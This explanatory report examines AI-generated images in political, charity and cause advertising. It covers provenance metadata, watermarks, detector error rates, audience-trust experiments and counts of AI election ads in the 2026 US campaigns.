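# AI-generated images in political, charity and cause advertising: detection, disclosure and audience trust

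## What counts as an AI-generated image in campaign advertising, and what does trust mean here?

Advocacy advertising seeks a vote, a donation or support for a cause. In the past few years its makers have gained access to generative AI models, which produce images, video or sound from a written description. Charities adopted them early. Bünzli and Eppler (2026), in *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, give two examples from 2023: an exhibition by the conservation charity WWF UK about the decline of nature, and a set of Earth Day pictures in which Greenpeace Philippines presented young people's visions of a future without plastic. By early 2026 candidates for the US Senate in Texas were publishing AI videos of one another.

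An AI-generated image is a still or moving image made mostly or entirely by a generative AI model. A real photograph that a designer has only retouched with AI is an AI-edited image. Neither term implies that anyone meant to deceive.

### Three kinds of advertiser

Most voters never meet the candidates, so they rely largely on the campaign's word for claims about a voting record or a rival's conduct. But many election ads are attacks, and an attack can succeed even if it slightly lowers viewers' opinion of the sponsor, provided it lowers their opinion of the target much more.

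Issue groups ask people to back a policy or change their habits, often at some personal sacrifice. Bünzli and Eppler mention higher gasoline taxes, more expensive meat and stricter energy rules. The benefit is distant and the viewer cannot check it, so the appeal's success depends a good deal on whether the group seems honest.

Donors rarely see their money being spent by the charities they give to. *Public Trust in Charities 2026* (2026), a survey of 4,681 people for the Charity Commission, the regulator in England and Wales, found that 55% chose spending most of the money directly on the cause as one of the most important things in deciding whether to trust a charity. Among people who had given money, 48% of those with high trust in charities gave at least monthly, against 20% of those with low trust. This correlation doesn't show that trust causes giving, because better-off people both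 trust charities more and have more to give, and the habit of giving may itself build trust.

Political, charity and cause advertising overlap, since groups like Greenpeace both raise money and campaign on policy. The sensible way to sort an ad is by what the sponsor asks for in it. A partisan who forgives a candidate's fake video may not forgive a charity's fake image of a child, so a study of one kind of ad is weak evidence about the other.

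### Why campaigns use these images

The obvious attractions of AI-generated images are cost and speed. *Artificial Authenticity*, a 2026 University of East Anglia report on 171 AI-generated images from 17 organisations, links charities' interest in them to shrinking humanitarian budgets and pressure to produce material faster. Bünzli and Eppler made photograph-like pictures of flooded cities with the image generator Midjourney on a subscription of $30 a month, a small fraction of what it costs to send a photographer abroad.

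Privacy is a more respectable reason to use AI images. Bond, the British network of development organisations, accepts in *Artificial authenticity*, its commentary on the East Anglia research, that they can make ethical sense for survivors of conflict, abuse or displacement, whom a camera might traumatise again. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Amnesty International said it had used AI images, which it later withdrew, to avoid exposing real protesters.

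Photographers cannot capture some scenes, such as a coastline as it will look after decades of sea-level rise. PRIO describes how the Australian law firm Maurice Blackburn worked with an advertising agency to illustrate conditions in offshore migrant detention camps, based on what former detainees had told its lawyers.

### From retouched photograph to deepfake

AI images can be ranked by how badly they could mislead someone about what happened.

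At the mild end is the AI-edited photograph. Suppose a food bank has a real picture of its volunteers and uses AI to erase a passer-by or brighten a grey sky. The volunteers were there and did what the picture shows. (An edit that changes what they appear to be doing is a different matter.)

The next category is illustration, which sensible viewers don't mistake for a record of events. The Texas Tribune, a nonprofit news organisation, reviewed five months of Facebook and YouTube ads before the state's March 2026 primary. It found that Senator John Cornyn had posted AI pictures of the Democrat James Talarico as "Taxula", a vampire in a suit clutching a tax bill, and of the former congressman Beto O'Rourke as "Franken-Beto", a stitched-together monster.

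Invented people or scenes that look like photographs are more deceptive. One ad for Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, ended with her in the middle of a giant crowd. Google's chatbot Gemini identified the image as made with Google's AI, and the Tribune noticed blurred faces and body outlines further back, though it could not be certain that the image was AI-generated. Crockett's campaign responded to criticism of the ad without addressing whether it had used AI. Charities also often use a photographic style in their AI images. The East Anglia researchers judged that nearly 70% of the 171 AI-generated images in their collection were meant to look photorealistic, but this figure does not show how common AI images are in charity advertising.

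Deepfakes, at the far end, are AI-generated or AI-edited media that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Kat Wall, a Republican candidate for the Texas House, published a video with a cloned voice and manipulated footage of her opponent Angelia Orr, alongside fake versions of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. At the very end, a narrator says the ad is a parody using AI video tools.

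Wall's closing line points to a weakness in ranking images by how much they could deceive, since a fake that everyone recognises deceives nobody. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, dealt with this by asking separately whether the use of AI in each portrayal of a politician is obvious or hidden, and whether the portrayal flatters or attacks. They drew on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections there.

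| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fake": India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, with religious iconography | "Auth fake": a candidate's speech dubbed into other languages with the candidate's approval |
| Attacking | "Deep roast": two opposition leaders' faces swapped into a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deepfake": a speech altered to include controversial statements |

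Daepp and colleagues found relatively few cases in the bottom right-hand box. One Indian consultant told them that his team had made a candidate's image "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was AI, and that the image still got the message across. But Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told the Tribune that many people scrolling quickly mistake parody for the real thing.

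Daepp and colleagues' narrow definition of "deepfake" is one of several. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, used a language model to sort the definitions in 826 academic papers and found a usable one in 659. About 95% of those definitions covered putting one person's identity onto another, as in a face swap, while only 6% covered wholly invented people. Deceptive intent appeared in 95% and non-deceptive uses in 17%, with some papers allowing for both. A pollster asking about "deepfakes" and a researcher counting them may well mean different things. The broad definition, a real person shown doing what they did not do, suits advertising better because it leaves open whether the viewer was fooled and whether the subject agreed. Many US state laws on election media instead apply to "materially deceptive" content, roughly a realistic fake likely to mislead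 a reasonable viewer, though the wording varies by state.

### How the public finds out

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, distinguish three routes by which AI use comes to light.

The first is direct disclosure, usually an AI label, which is words or a symbol on or beside the ad showing viewers that the advertiser used AI. Laws often call it a disclaimer. Its weakness is that it depends on the advertiser's honesty or fear of a penalty.

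Indirect disclosure is evidence of AI use that comes from somewhere other than the ad, such as a campaign's spending reports. An American candidate who pays for an image generator may have to list the payment. But a candidate who uses a free tool has nothing to list, and one who buys AI software along with other technical services can report one combined sum. Gueorguieva and colleagues also count labels that platforms add, such as the ones Instagram attaches to images from certain AI tools, as indirect disclosure. These labels look like any other AI label to viewers, even though the advertiser did not add them.

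When nobody has disclosed whether an image is AI-generated, investigators may look for provenance metadata (a signed record, stored with the file, of how it was made and edited) or a watermark (a signal that the generator hides in the image so that software can recognise it later). They may also run a detector, software that judges the image from its content alone. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-generated images that it correctly flags, and its false positive rate is the share of other images that it wrongly flags. Both affect any estimate of prevalence, the true share of images in a collection that are AI-generated.

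### Four things that studies call "trust"

When a headline reports that AI images damage trust, the researchers behind it may have measured any of several things.

Message credibility is how believable viewers find the ad itself. Appelman and Sundar (2016), in *Measuring message credibility*, built a scale for news content on which people rate how well "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" describe it. "Authentic" is awkward to apply to AI images, because a viewer who learns that a charity generated its photograph of a flood may rate the ad as less authentic while still believing what it says about the flood.

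Source trust is how honest and reliable the organisation or candidate behind the ad seems to viewers. Bünzli and Eppler measured a version of it by asking, in effect, whether the sender seemed credible, reliable and well-meaning. They also measured reactance, the anger and counter-arguing people respond with when they feel pushed or manipulated. Reactance can rise without source trust changing, for instance when viewers think a group is honest but resent its tone.

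Researchers do not separate trust, source credibility and message credibility very well. Hanimann, Heimann and colleagues (2023), in *Believing in Credibility Measures*, reviewed 181 articles from nearly seventy years of media research and found that most authors distinguish source credibility from message credibility in theory but not in their questionnaires. Hanimann and colleagues propose that trust is an attitude based on past experience, while credibility is a judgement made on the spot. By that standard, much of the "source trust" measured in experiments is credibility, because someone who has just seen a single ad from an unfamiliar group has no past experience of it.

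Sector trust is confidence in a whole class of organisations. The Charity Commission's surveyors ask people how much trust and confidence they have in charities overall, from 0 (none at all) to 10 (complete). The average in 2026 was 6.5, behind doctors at 7.1 and ahead of banks at 6.2, and it has stayed between 6.2 and 6.5 since 2020. An average that steady would barely change after one organisation's bad week, so it is a poor way to judge a particular AI campaign. It would be relevant if AI images gradually made people doubt charity pictures in general.

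The last outcome is behaviour, meaning whether people give money, sign up or vote. Survey answers about behaviour also depend on how the question is worded. The Charity Commission's *Measuring public trust in charities* (2026) reports that in 2025, 48% of people said yes to a single question asking whether they had donated money or goods or raised funds. A year later, when surveyors asked about each activity separately, 70% reported at least one. The Commission does not believe that giving had jumped. Two polls about AI images can differ just as widely because of their wording, even if opinion has not changed.

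### How a survey experiment works

Survey experiments can test whether AI images affect trust in the groups that use them. Researchers randomly assign respondents to see different versions of a message, such as the same appeal with a photograph or with an AI image, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political scientists, explains that this is why researchers can read a difference in answers as an effect of the version. An ordinary survey can show that people who dislike AI images also distrust the groups that use them, but it cannot show which attitude came first or whether something else causes both.

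The open textbook chapter *Experiments* distinguishes random assignment from random sampling, which concerns who gets into a study. Bünzli and Eppler recruited Americans through Prolific, a commercial panel of people who take online surveys. Their comparisons can be sound within that panel but may not show how regular donors, or people who never fill in surveys, would react.

In the largest of their three experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see a text-only climate appeal, the same appeal with a realistic AI disaster image, or the appeal and image with an AI label. Random assignment makes it legitimate to compare those three groups. But the researchers also split the people who saw the unlabelled image by whether they took it for a photograph, which was not randomly assigned. Those who suspected AI may have been warier of climate campaigners to begin with. The researchers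 also dropped 34 people from the labelled group for failing to identify the image as AI-generated, with no matching exclusion in the other groups. This is a small number in a final sample of 1,494, but it means that chance alone no longer determined who was in each group.

Results often come in standard deviations, a unit that lets readers compare studies with different answer scales. The standard deviation is a measure of how spread out people's answers are; when answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds lie within one standard deviation of the average. Take an invented case. Five hundred people see a charity ad with a photograph and rate the charity's honesty at 4.8 out of 7 on average. Another 500 see the ad with an AI image and give it 4.5. The standard deviation in both groups is 1.5. The effect is then

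(4.5 − 4.8) ÷ 1.5 = −0.2 standard deviations.

On a bell curve, that puts the middle person in the AI group at about the 42nd percentile of the photograph group, instead of the 50th. The loss is real, but most people's opinions in the two groups overlap. Whether the gap could be due to chance also depends on the number of people in each group. With 500 in each, the margin of error on the 0.3-point gap is about 0.19 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 in each, the margin grows to about 0.42, and the same gap could easily be noise.

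Most of these studies measure only what people say they would do. Saying yes commits respondents to nothing, they may answer to look generous, and they would pay or vote later, when the ad has faded from memory. Bünzli and Eppler acknowledge that their own outcome, stated willingness to make sacrifices for the climate, is only a stand-in for behaviour. *Do Words Matter*, a 2026 study of how news coverage affects support for climate activists, also treats tangible sacrifice as the test that matters.

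Researchers can do better by giving respondents a real decision to make. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) showed 2,870 British adults an article with either a photograph or an AI image, then measured their trust in the news outlet and demand for its newsletter. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from the future, in some cases supposedly from their own child, and recorded donations to an environmental charity. The letters raised concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on donations or on stated support for climate policy. The experiment used text rather than images, but it suggests that greater concern may not lead to donations. Votes are harder to observe because the ballot is secret. American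 researchers can check public records for whether someone voted, but they have to rely on what people tell them about how they voted.

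## How can anyone tell that an image was made with AI?

Anyone looking at a campaign ad can try to tell whether an image was made with AI by reading the provenance metadata in the file, testing for a watermark, running a detector or judging by eye. The first two methods work only if the maker of the image, or of the software used to make it, added the metadata or watermark. The other two are guesses based on appearance and are often wrong.

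### Signed records

The main standard for provenance metadata is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft co-founded.

Suppose a charity's designer generates a picture of a flooded village with a tool that supports the C2PA standard. The tool writes statements about the file, such as which tool made it and when, and computes a hash, a short code derived from the image data that changes if the data changes. It then signs the statements and the hash with a secret key, using a certificate that identifies the signer. C2PA calls the resulting bundle a manifest. If the designer later edits the picture in software that supports the standard, such as Adobe's, the software can add a signed record of the edits.

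To check the manifest, a program recomputes the hash, compares it with the signed one, tests the signature and looks up the signer on a list of trusted signers. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) explain that passing these checks shows the file has not changed since signing, but not that the manifest's statements are accurate. The owner of an ordinary PC controls every program on it, so a determined owner can get the signing software to sign false statements. Older kinds of photo metadata, such as the Exif data that cameras write, are weaker still because they are unsigned and anyone can rewrite them.

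*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), an outside critique, notes that the C2PA specifications make only two security claims. A checker can detect tampering with the credentials, and it can detect changes to the file outside an "exclusion range" that the check skips. The paper also argues that some of C2PA's advocates have oversold the technology, which was not designed to determine whether an image is authentic.

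For advertising, the bigger problem is that the manifest gets lost. Screenshots, re-encoding (saving the file again in another format or at another quality) and most upload paths strip it out, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). An ad may go through several of these steps before it reaches a voter. So although a valid manifest is good evidence, a missing one doesn't show whether an image was made with AI.

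An advertiser who wants to hide an image's origin can also delete its manifest. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that to deter deletion, platforms would have to treat a missing manifest as suspicious, which is fair only if genuine photographs carry manifests too. Some now do. Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to sign its pictures in 2023, and Google, Nikon and Canon have since released devices that can. But a charity's older photographs have no signatures, and neither do pictures taken on older phones.

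### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture itself, so a screenshot doesn't automatically destroy it. The most widely used is Google DeepMind's SynthID, and *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built. After the generator makes the picture as usual, a neural network called the encoder makes tiny changes to the pixels. A second network, the decoder, is trained to detect them.

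The engineers train the two networks, an encoder and a decoder, together. The encoder adds a mark to a picture, and the decoder should detect it even after everyday alterations such as cropping or compression, without finding a mark in unmarked pictures altered in the same way. The visible difference between the original and marked pictures must stay below a set limit. A higher limit makes the mark more likely to survive alterations but easier to see. To test visibility, team members compared the two versions side by side and tried to pick out the marked one, and the team aimed for results close to chance. Black-and-white pictures and logos with a few flat colours were harder to mark invisibly, which is a small drawback for advertising, where logos are common.

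The decoder gives each image a score, and engineers choose the cut-off above which the image counts as marked. They set it very high because a false alarm labels somebody's photograph as AI-generated. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that the version for partner companies caught 99.72% of marked images under worst-case alterations, with false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked ones. The next best method caught 83.37%.

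Those are excellent figures, but they apply only to images that carry the mark. In October 2026 Google opened a website where anyone can upload a file and test it for SynthID. The site covers media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a Korean internet company. Apple is due to join, according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026). The site would presumably find no mark in the images of flooded cities that Bünzli and Eppler made with Midjourney for their climate experiments, or in an image that a campaign makes on its own computer using an open model with no watermarking step.

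A positive result doesn't show whether AI made the whole image or only edited it. Google's sample result reads "was made or edited with Google AI", so a food bank that used Google AI to brighten the sky in a real photograph gets the same answer as one that used it to generate pictures of volunteers who don't exist. The site also bans bulk checking by software, Rijo notes, so a researcher can't use it to check a hundred thousand campaign images.

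People can sometimes remove a watermark deliberately, and Young and colleagues cite researchers who achieved near-perfect removal with little damage to the picture. Ordinary editing may be enough to defeat weaker systems. In July 2026, Reuters found that Meta's checker missed Meta's own AI images after cropping. Young and colleagues recommend using a watermark and a manifest together. The watermark can hold an identification number that points to a stored copy of the manifest, so a checker can recover the full record after a platform has stripped it from the file.

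### Detectors

If an image carries no mark, the remaining software option is a detector. Its builders collect a large set of photographs and AI-generated images, label them, and train a neural network to tell the two apart. The network then scores new images, and those above a threshold count as AI-generated. Many detectors learn fine traces that particular generators leave in the pixels, so they can fail on images from a new generator, which may leave different traces, or on compressed images, which lose fine detail.

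Suppose an election office tests a detector on 100 images it knows are AI-generated and 100 it knows are photographs. The detector flags 60 of the AI-generated images and 5 of the photographs. Its sensitivity is 60 ÷ 100 = 60%, and its false positive rate is 5 ÷ 100 = 5%.

That sounds like a tool whose flags are nearly always right. But suppose the office runs it on 1,000 campaign images, of which 100 are AI-generated. It flags 60 of those and 5% of the 900 photographs, which is 45, so 45 of its 105 flags are wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 are AI-generated, it flags 12 of them and 49 photographs, and four flags in five are wrong. The detector is the same in both cases. (The same arithmetic distorts any count of AI ads, so researchers have to correct for it.)

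Published accuracy figures for AI-image detectors vary widely with the test images. In *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025), two older detectors did well on images from certain generators but failed on newer ones. On images as they appear online, with varied compression and unknown editing, most detectors reached about 60% accuracy, though B-Free and DDA passed 80%. *TextRich* (2026) used text-heavy images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, which are closer to posters and infographics than most test sets. The best detector in that test, NPR, lost little accuracy when images were blurred but a lot under JPEG compression, and social media platforms compress nearly everything people upload.

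*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest recent test of AI-image detection and the most relevant here. It contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, most of them in connection with news events and false claims, and 638 photographs of similar subjects. The researchers tested ten ordinary detectors, six specialist forgery-detection models that can explain their verdicts in words, and eight general multimodal models, which are chatbot-style systems that accept pictures as well as text. They asked the general models whether AI had made or altered each image, and why.

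| | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Share of flags that are right if 1 image in 10 is AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detectors (average of 10) | 28% | 12% | 21% |
| Specialist forgery models (average of 6) | 39% | 18% | 19% |
| General multimodal models (average of 8) | 52% | 6% | 51% |
| Best single model, Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60% | 1.6% | 81% |

The last column applies the election office's calculation to the rates Yu and colleagues measured. On average, about four in five of an ordinary detector's flags would be wrong.

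All ten ordinary detectors did worse in Yu and colleagues' test than their own averages on eight older benchmarks. The test measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of AI images caught and the share of photographs correctly passed, so random guessing scores 50%. One detector fell from 95% to 61%. B-Free and DDA, the two that had passed 80% on earlier online collections, scored 67% and 65%. At least three-quarters of all the systems wrongly labelled the same 37% of AI images as real, so a vote among several detectors would not catch those images.

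General models did better partly because they could draw on knowledge of the world. The Kimi model rejected a cropped picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, citing the sign's survival of the wildfire as well as irregular letters and flames. GPT accepted the same picture because the light and terrain looked right. This kind of knowledge helps with fake events involving famous people or places, but it is less likely to help with a charity's picture of an unnamed child, since there is no event to check it against.

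General models also use whatever surrounds the picture. For 126 images, the researchers had both the original post and a crop without the surrounding text. Cropping cut the general models' sensitivity by 13 percentage points on average, and one GPT model's fell from 62% to 34%. In one case, GPT rejected a train scene because it carried the visible mark of OpenAI's video generator Sora, then accepted the crop as plausible news footage. Some of the general models' lead over other detectors therefore comes from reading labels, which helps on a feed but not when an advertiser has removed them.

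AI-edited photographs were hard to detect. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 edited images, and in 17 of these pairs, most systems called both versions real.

The benchmark probably doesn't transfer exactly to advertising. Its compilers included only images with a documented origin, so it lacks fakes that were never exposed, and some of its images may have been in a general model's training data. They also left out obviously stylised artwork, but most people can tell without software that an image like "Taxula" is not a photograph. A campaign's own high-quality file might be easier to judge than a reposted copy. Young and colleagues guess that Microsoft's in-house detectors are about 95% accurate when the generator is known and nobody has tampered with the file, but an ad made with a brand-new generator and shared on a social network meets neither condition.

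### What people can see

Ordinary viewers are also bad at detecting AI-made media. A meta-analysis of earlier experiments by Diel and colleagues, cited in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), found that people did not do significantly better than chance.

Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, showed 292 British adults ten images each, half of them AI-generated. Many of the images had circulated as disinformation before fact-checkers debunked them. Participants saw each image for ten seconds, then said whether it was AI-generated and how confident they were. People who saw the less realistic set recognised 67% of the AI images. Those who saw the more realistic set recognised 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and were slightly less confident. Participants knew that some of the images were AI-generated and were looking for them, whereas someone scrolling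 past an ad has had no such warning.

Studies that count AI ads by hand depend on how accurately trained coders can identify them. Diel and colleagues' review found that some forms of training and assistance improved detection, but the starting point was chance-level performance, and coders' accuracy on campaign images can't be inferred from that improvement. Training that teaches the current giveaways, such as the blurred faces that the Texas Tribune noticed in Jasmine Crockett's crowd, also goes out of date quickly. A research team that relies on coders should test them on images of known origin, as it would a detector, and publish how often they mistake real images for AI and AI images for real.

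Farooq and de Vreese also tested whether a detector's verdict would change people's answers. After each answer, they showed the participant the verdict of a commercial detector, Hive Moderation, warned that such tools are not 100% accurate, and offered a chance to change the answer. Participants switched on 34% of the less realistic images and 41% of the more realistic ones. Each extra point of confidence on the seven-point scale cut the odds of switching by about 18%. Younger participants and those who felt positive about AI were more likely to switch.

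The readiness to switch was a good thing here because Hive was right about every image, which is why Farooq and de Vreese had chosen it. They don't know how many people would have followed a wrong verdict, and Yu and colleagues' results suggest that wrong verdicts are common outside the laboratory. The worrying case is an unsure viewer looking at a realistic fake that the detector passes as real. Young and colleagues describe a related paradox in which people trust detectors more as detectors improve, so the remaining misses do more harm.

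### Real photographs mistaken for AI

Detectors can also flag real photographs as AI-generated, which can be just as damaging to an honest campaign. An aid agency whose photograph of a bombed clinic is wrongly flagged may be accused of faking the suffering it wants donors to relieve. In Yu and colleagues' test, the false positive rate ranged from 1.4% for the most conservative general model to almost 50% for one specialist model. Flagging so many images also gave that specialist model the highest sensitivity of all 24 systems.

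Watermarks and metadata produce this error differently. If a photographer uses an AI tool to remove a speck of dust, a checker may report the photo as made or edited with AI. Photographers have complained that Meta put "Made with AI" labels on genuine pictures. Farooq and de Vreese observe that people can also exploit general doubt about images to make others distrust real ones.

Young and colleagues call the deliberate version a reversal attack. For example, an opponent could feed a genuine photograph of a large rally to an image generator, get back a near-identical copy, and run the copy through a detector, which correctly identifies it as AI-generated. The opponent could then publish that result as proof that the original photograph is fake. A forger can also add a watermark to a genuine picture.

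Young and colleagues think the only trustworthy defence is a digital signature on the original file. This gives charities and campaigns a reason to sign their real photographs, whatever they do about AI images. But signing can be difficult for the people who need it most. A camera with no internet connection has to sign its own files, which Young and colleagues argue is trustworthy only if the camera has secure hardware to protect the process. A freelancer with an old camera in a war zone may have no way to produce a trustworthy signature, and Young and colleagues worry that audiences will start to dismiss legitimate pictures like these because they are unsigned.

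### Checking a single ad

A viewer who sees a suspicious ad on a phone has only a few seconds and a compressed copy, which has probably lost its manifest. The viewer can save the image and upload it to Google's site, where a hit is strong evidence that an AI tool from one of the participating companies made or edited it. A "not detected" result should not change the viewer's opinion. If the ad shows a public event, it is worth asking a chatbot about it, preferably using the whole post instead of a crop. Looking closely at the faces may expose a crude fake, but not a good one.

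A regulator can ask the advertiser for the original file, which may still contain the manifest. Young and colleagues would keep weaker signals off public displays because they might confuse people, but want companies to give forensic investigators access to them. A detector's flag is a fair reason to open an inquiry, but error rates like those in the table would make it a poor basis for a fine. Even with conclusive proof that AI made the image, the regulator must still decide whether the ad was materially deceptive, which depends on what viewers would believe.

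Journalists can use all of the same tools, ideally on the best available copy of the file and with more than one signal, but their main advantage is that they can investigate. Yu and colleagues' reviewers chose images for the benchmark using creators' admissions, visible generation marks, published investigations and comparisons with an original photograph, and never used a detector. In one case, somebody edited two parked vehicles out of a picture of a shopfront and submitted it as evidence of having cleared a fire hazard. None of the 24 systems could tell the edited version from the original. The edit is known because a Chinese news outlet, Dazhong News, reported it.

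## How much political advertising uses AI images, and how much of it says so?

Nobody has a full count of AI-generated political ads because it is hard to identify even one. Some researchers keep a list and add an ad once they are satisfied that its makers used AI. Others run a detector over a large collection of campaign material.

The main American list of political ads that use AI had reached 220 ads by 11 October 2026. About $137 million had been spent on them, and about a quarter carried an AI label. The largest detector study covers campaign images from 2023 to 2025. Its detector flagged about 6% of the images, and none of the 505 flagged posts checked for a label had one. Both counts cover only American elections. The University of East Anglia has a collection of 171 charity images, but it can't show how much charity advertising uses AI because every image in it is AI-generated.

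### The Wesleyan list

The Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a university research group that tracks American election advertising, published its first count of AI ads on 28 May 2026. Its staff follow news reports about AI ads, search for ads with a disclaimer that mentions AI, and watch for deepfakes and AI-looking visuals in the ads they already study. They also use reports from AdImpact, a company that monitors political advertising. When a coder suspects that an ad uses AI, the team must confirm it before listing the ad. AdImpact then estimates how much the sponsor spent to show the ad on broadcast television, streaming television and digital platforms.

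The group updated the list in September and again in October, when the total appeared in the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

| Published | Ads | Spending | Ads with an AI label | Republican sponsors | Democratic sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% | 70% | 18% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% | 80% | 11% |
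| 15 October 2026 | 220 | over $137 million | 27% | 81% | 12% |

AI advertising was certainly growing. Twenty of the 33 ads on the May list had first appeared since the start of April. But the list also grew because the researchers' coders had only just started looking for AI in May and hadn't yet worked through all the ads that had already aired. Some of the 131 ads they added over the summer may therefore date from May or earlier.

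The same problem affects the fall in labelling. Labels appeared on 16 of the 33 ads in May, about 51 of 164 in September, and 59 or 60 of 220 in October, so only eight or nine of the 56 ads added between September and October had one. In May the group relied heavily on searching for disclaimers, which favours labelled ads. An unlabelled ad was included only if a reporter, AdImpact or one of the few coders then at work had noticed it. As the coders got through more footage, they would have found more unlabelled ads even if campaigns had kept labelling at the same rate.

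The true share of AI ads with a label is probably below 27%, because a label makes an ad much easier to find. Press coverage might bias the figure in the other direction, since reporters write about ads that look deceptive, and the sponsors of those ads may be less inclined to label them. But that effect would have to be strong to outweigh all the AI ads that nobody has noticed.

Advertisers also spent more per ad on the unlabelled ones. In September the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) reported that unlabelled ads made up 69% of the list but 78% of the spending, which works out at roughly $550,000 per unlabelled ad and $350,000 per labelled one.

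### Why the count is a minimum, and of what

Michael Franz, who directs the project with Erika Franklin Fowler and Travis Ridout, said that the team can catch obvious deepfakes, such as an ad in the Maine governor's race in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash. The team misses subtler uses. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the example of a generated handshake used in place of stock footage.

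No federal rule requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI, and Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the patchwork of state laws for the large number that don't. A trade survey suggests that AI use extends well beyond the 220 listed ads in 34 states. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that 83% of American political professionals now use AI for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. Most of that use could be drafting scripts and fundraising emails, so the survey doesn't show how many campaigns use AI images.

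The $137 million is a minimum for spending on ads that contain some AI. Wesleyan's team counts ads that AI "generated or enhanced", which includes AI-edited footage as well as wholly invented scenes. If a campaign puts one generated crowd at the end of a thirty-second ad of real footage, the whole cost of showing the ad goes into the total. AI images cost very little to make, and the total could be well above what campaigns paid to show them. The team may also have counted a few ads that contain no AI, because people are bad at spotting it, though the second check should keep that number down.

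These ads are still rare compared with everything else on the air. AdImpact expected political advertisers to spend $11.6 billion over the whole 2026 cycle, according to TV Tech's *Study*, and $137 million is about 1.2% of that.

Republican candidates and groups accounted for 81% of the listed ads in October and 88% of the spending. Rogelberg reports Ridout's explanation that campaigns worry about how their own voters will react to a new technology, and that Republican voters have heard their leaders praise AI. Independents and issue groups together accounted for 7% of the ads, or about 15, which is too few to support any conclusion about issue campaigns.

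### Poynter's $187 million

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times what campaigns spent on such ads in 2024, and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The journalism site Nieman Lab published the two-sentence item on 12 November, nine days after the elections. Deck credits the count to Loreben Tuquero of the Poynter Institute, a journalism training organisation, but doesn't explain how Tuquero arrived at it.

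The simplest explanation for the gap between $137 million and $187 million is that Wesleyan's October total stops on 11 October, before the last three weeks of the campaign, when spending is high. The total had grown by about $57 million in the previous five weeks or so, so adding another $50 million by polling day would require a faster but plausible pace. The $187 million figure also fits the comparison with 2024, since Wesleyan found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in that cycle and $187 million is about 3,700 times $50,000.

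The party share fits less well. On Wesleyan's October list, about 42 ads came from sponsors who weren't Republican. For those to be only 10% of the total, the list would have had to reach about 420 ads in three weeks, with every new ad coming from a Republican sponsor. It's more likely that the 90% is a share of spending, which was already 88% in October, or that Poynter worked from a different list. Without a published method, we can't tell, so the two totals don't reliably show a trend.

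The figure of "more than 3,000 times" is also rough. In May 2026 the Wesleyan team called its tracking of AI ads a new line of analysis, so it probably searched less thoroughly in 2024. The data support no more than Ridout's own description, that spending went from "about zero".

### Small labels and lawful silence

Viewers may not have noticed a label that the Wesleyan team recorded on an ad. One example is an ad about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas in 2026.

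In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for Senate races, published a video in which a lifelike AI version of Talarico reads out things he had posted on X years before and comments, "So true. So true." *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) explains that the posts are real but Talarico never filmed himself reading them. The words "AI-generated" appear in the lower right-hand corner, in type that is easy to miss (The Express Tribune, 2026). Someone tallying disclosures would count this ad as disclosed, the same as one whose narrator announces the use of AI. Even viewers who notice the label can't tell from it which part is fake, since "AI-generated" could apply to the posts as easily as to the man reading them.

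In June a conservative nonprofit, Citizens for Sanity, posted six ads with AI content mocking Talarico. In one he wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" about changing children's gender. Tuquero notes that Talarico said that month he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors. Facebook showed the ads roughly 1.4 million times. Later, an ad from the campaign of his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, showed an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender.

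Disclosure varied among other Texas ads. The Texas Tribune found that Paxton's video of Senator John Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett had a disclaimer at the end, where viewers who scrolled on early would miss it. A cartoonish clip of Crockett as a baby arguing with a baby Donald Trump had YouTube's notice for altered or synthetic content. Cornyn's video of his primary rival Wesley Hunt as a "show dog", which the Tribune thought more sophisticated than the others, had no disclosure.

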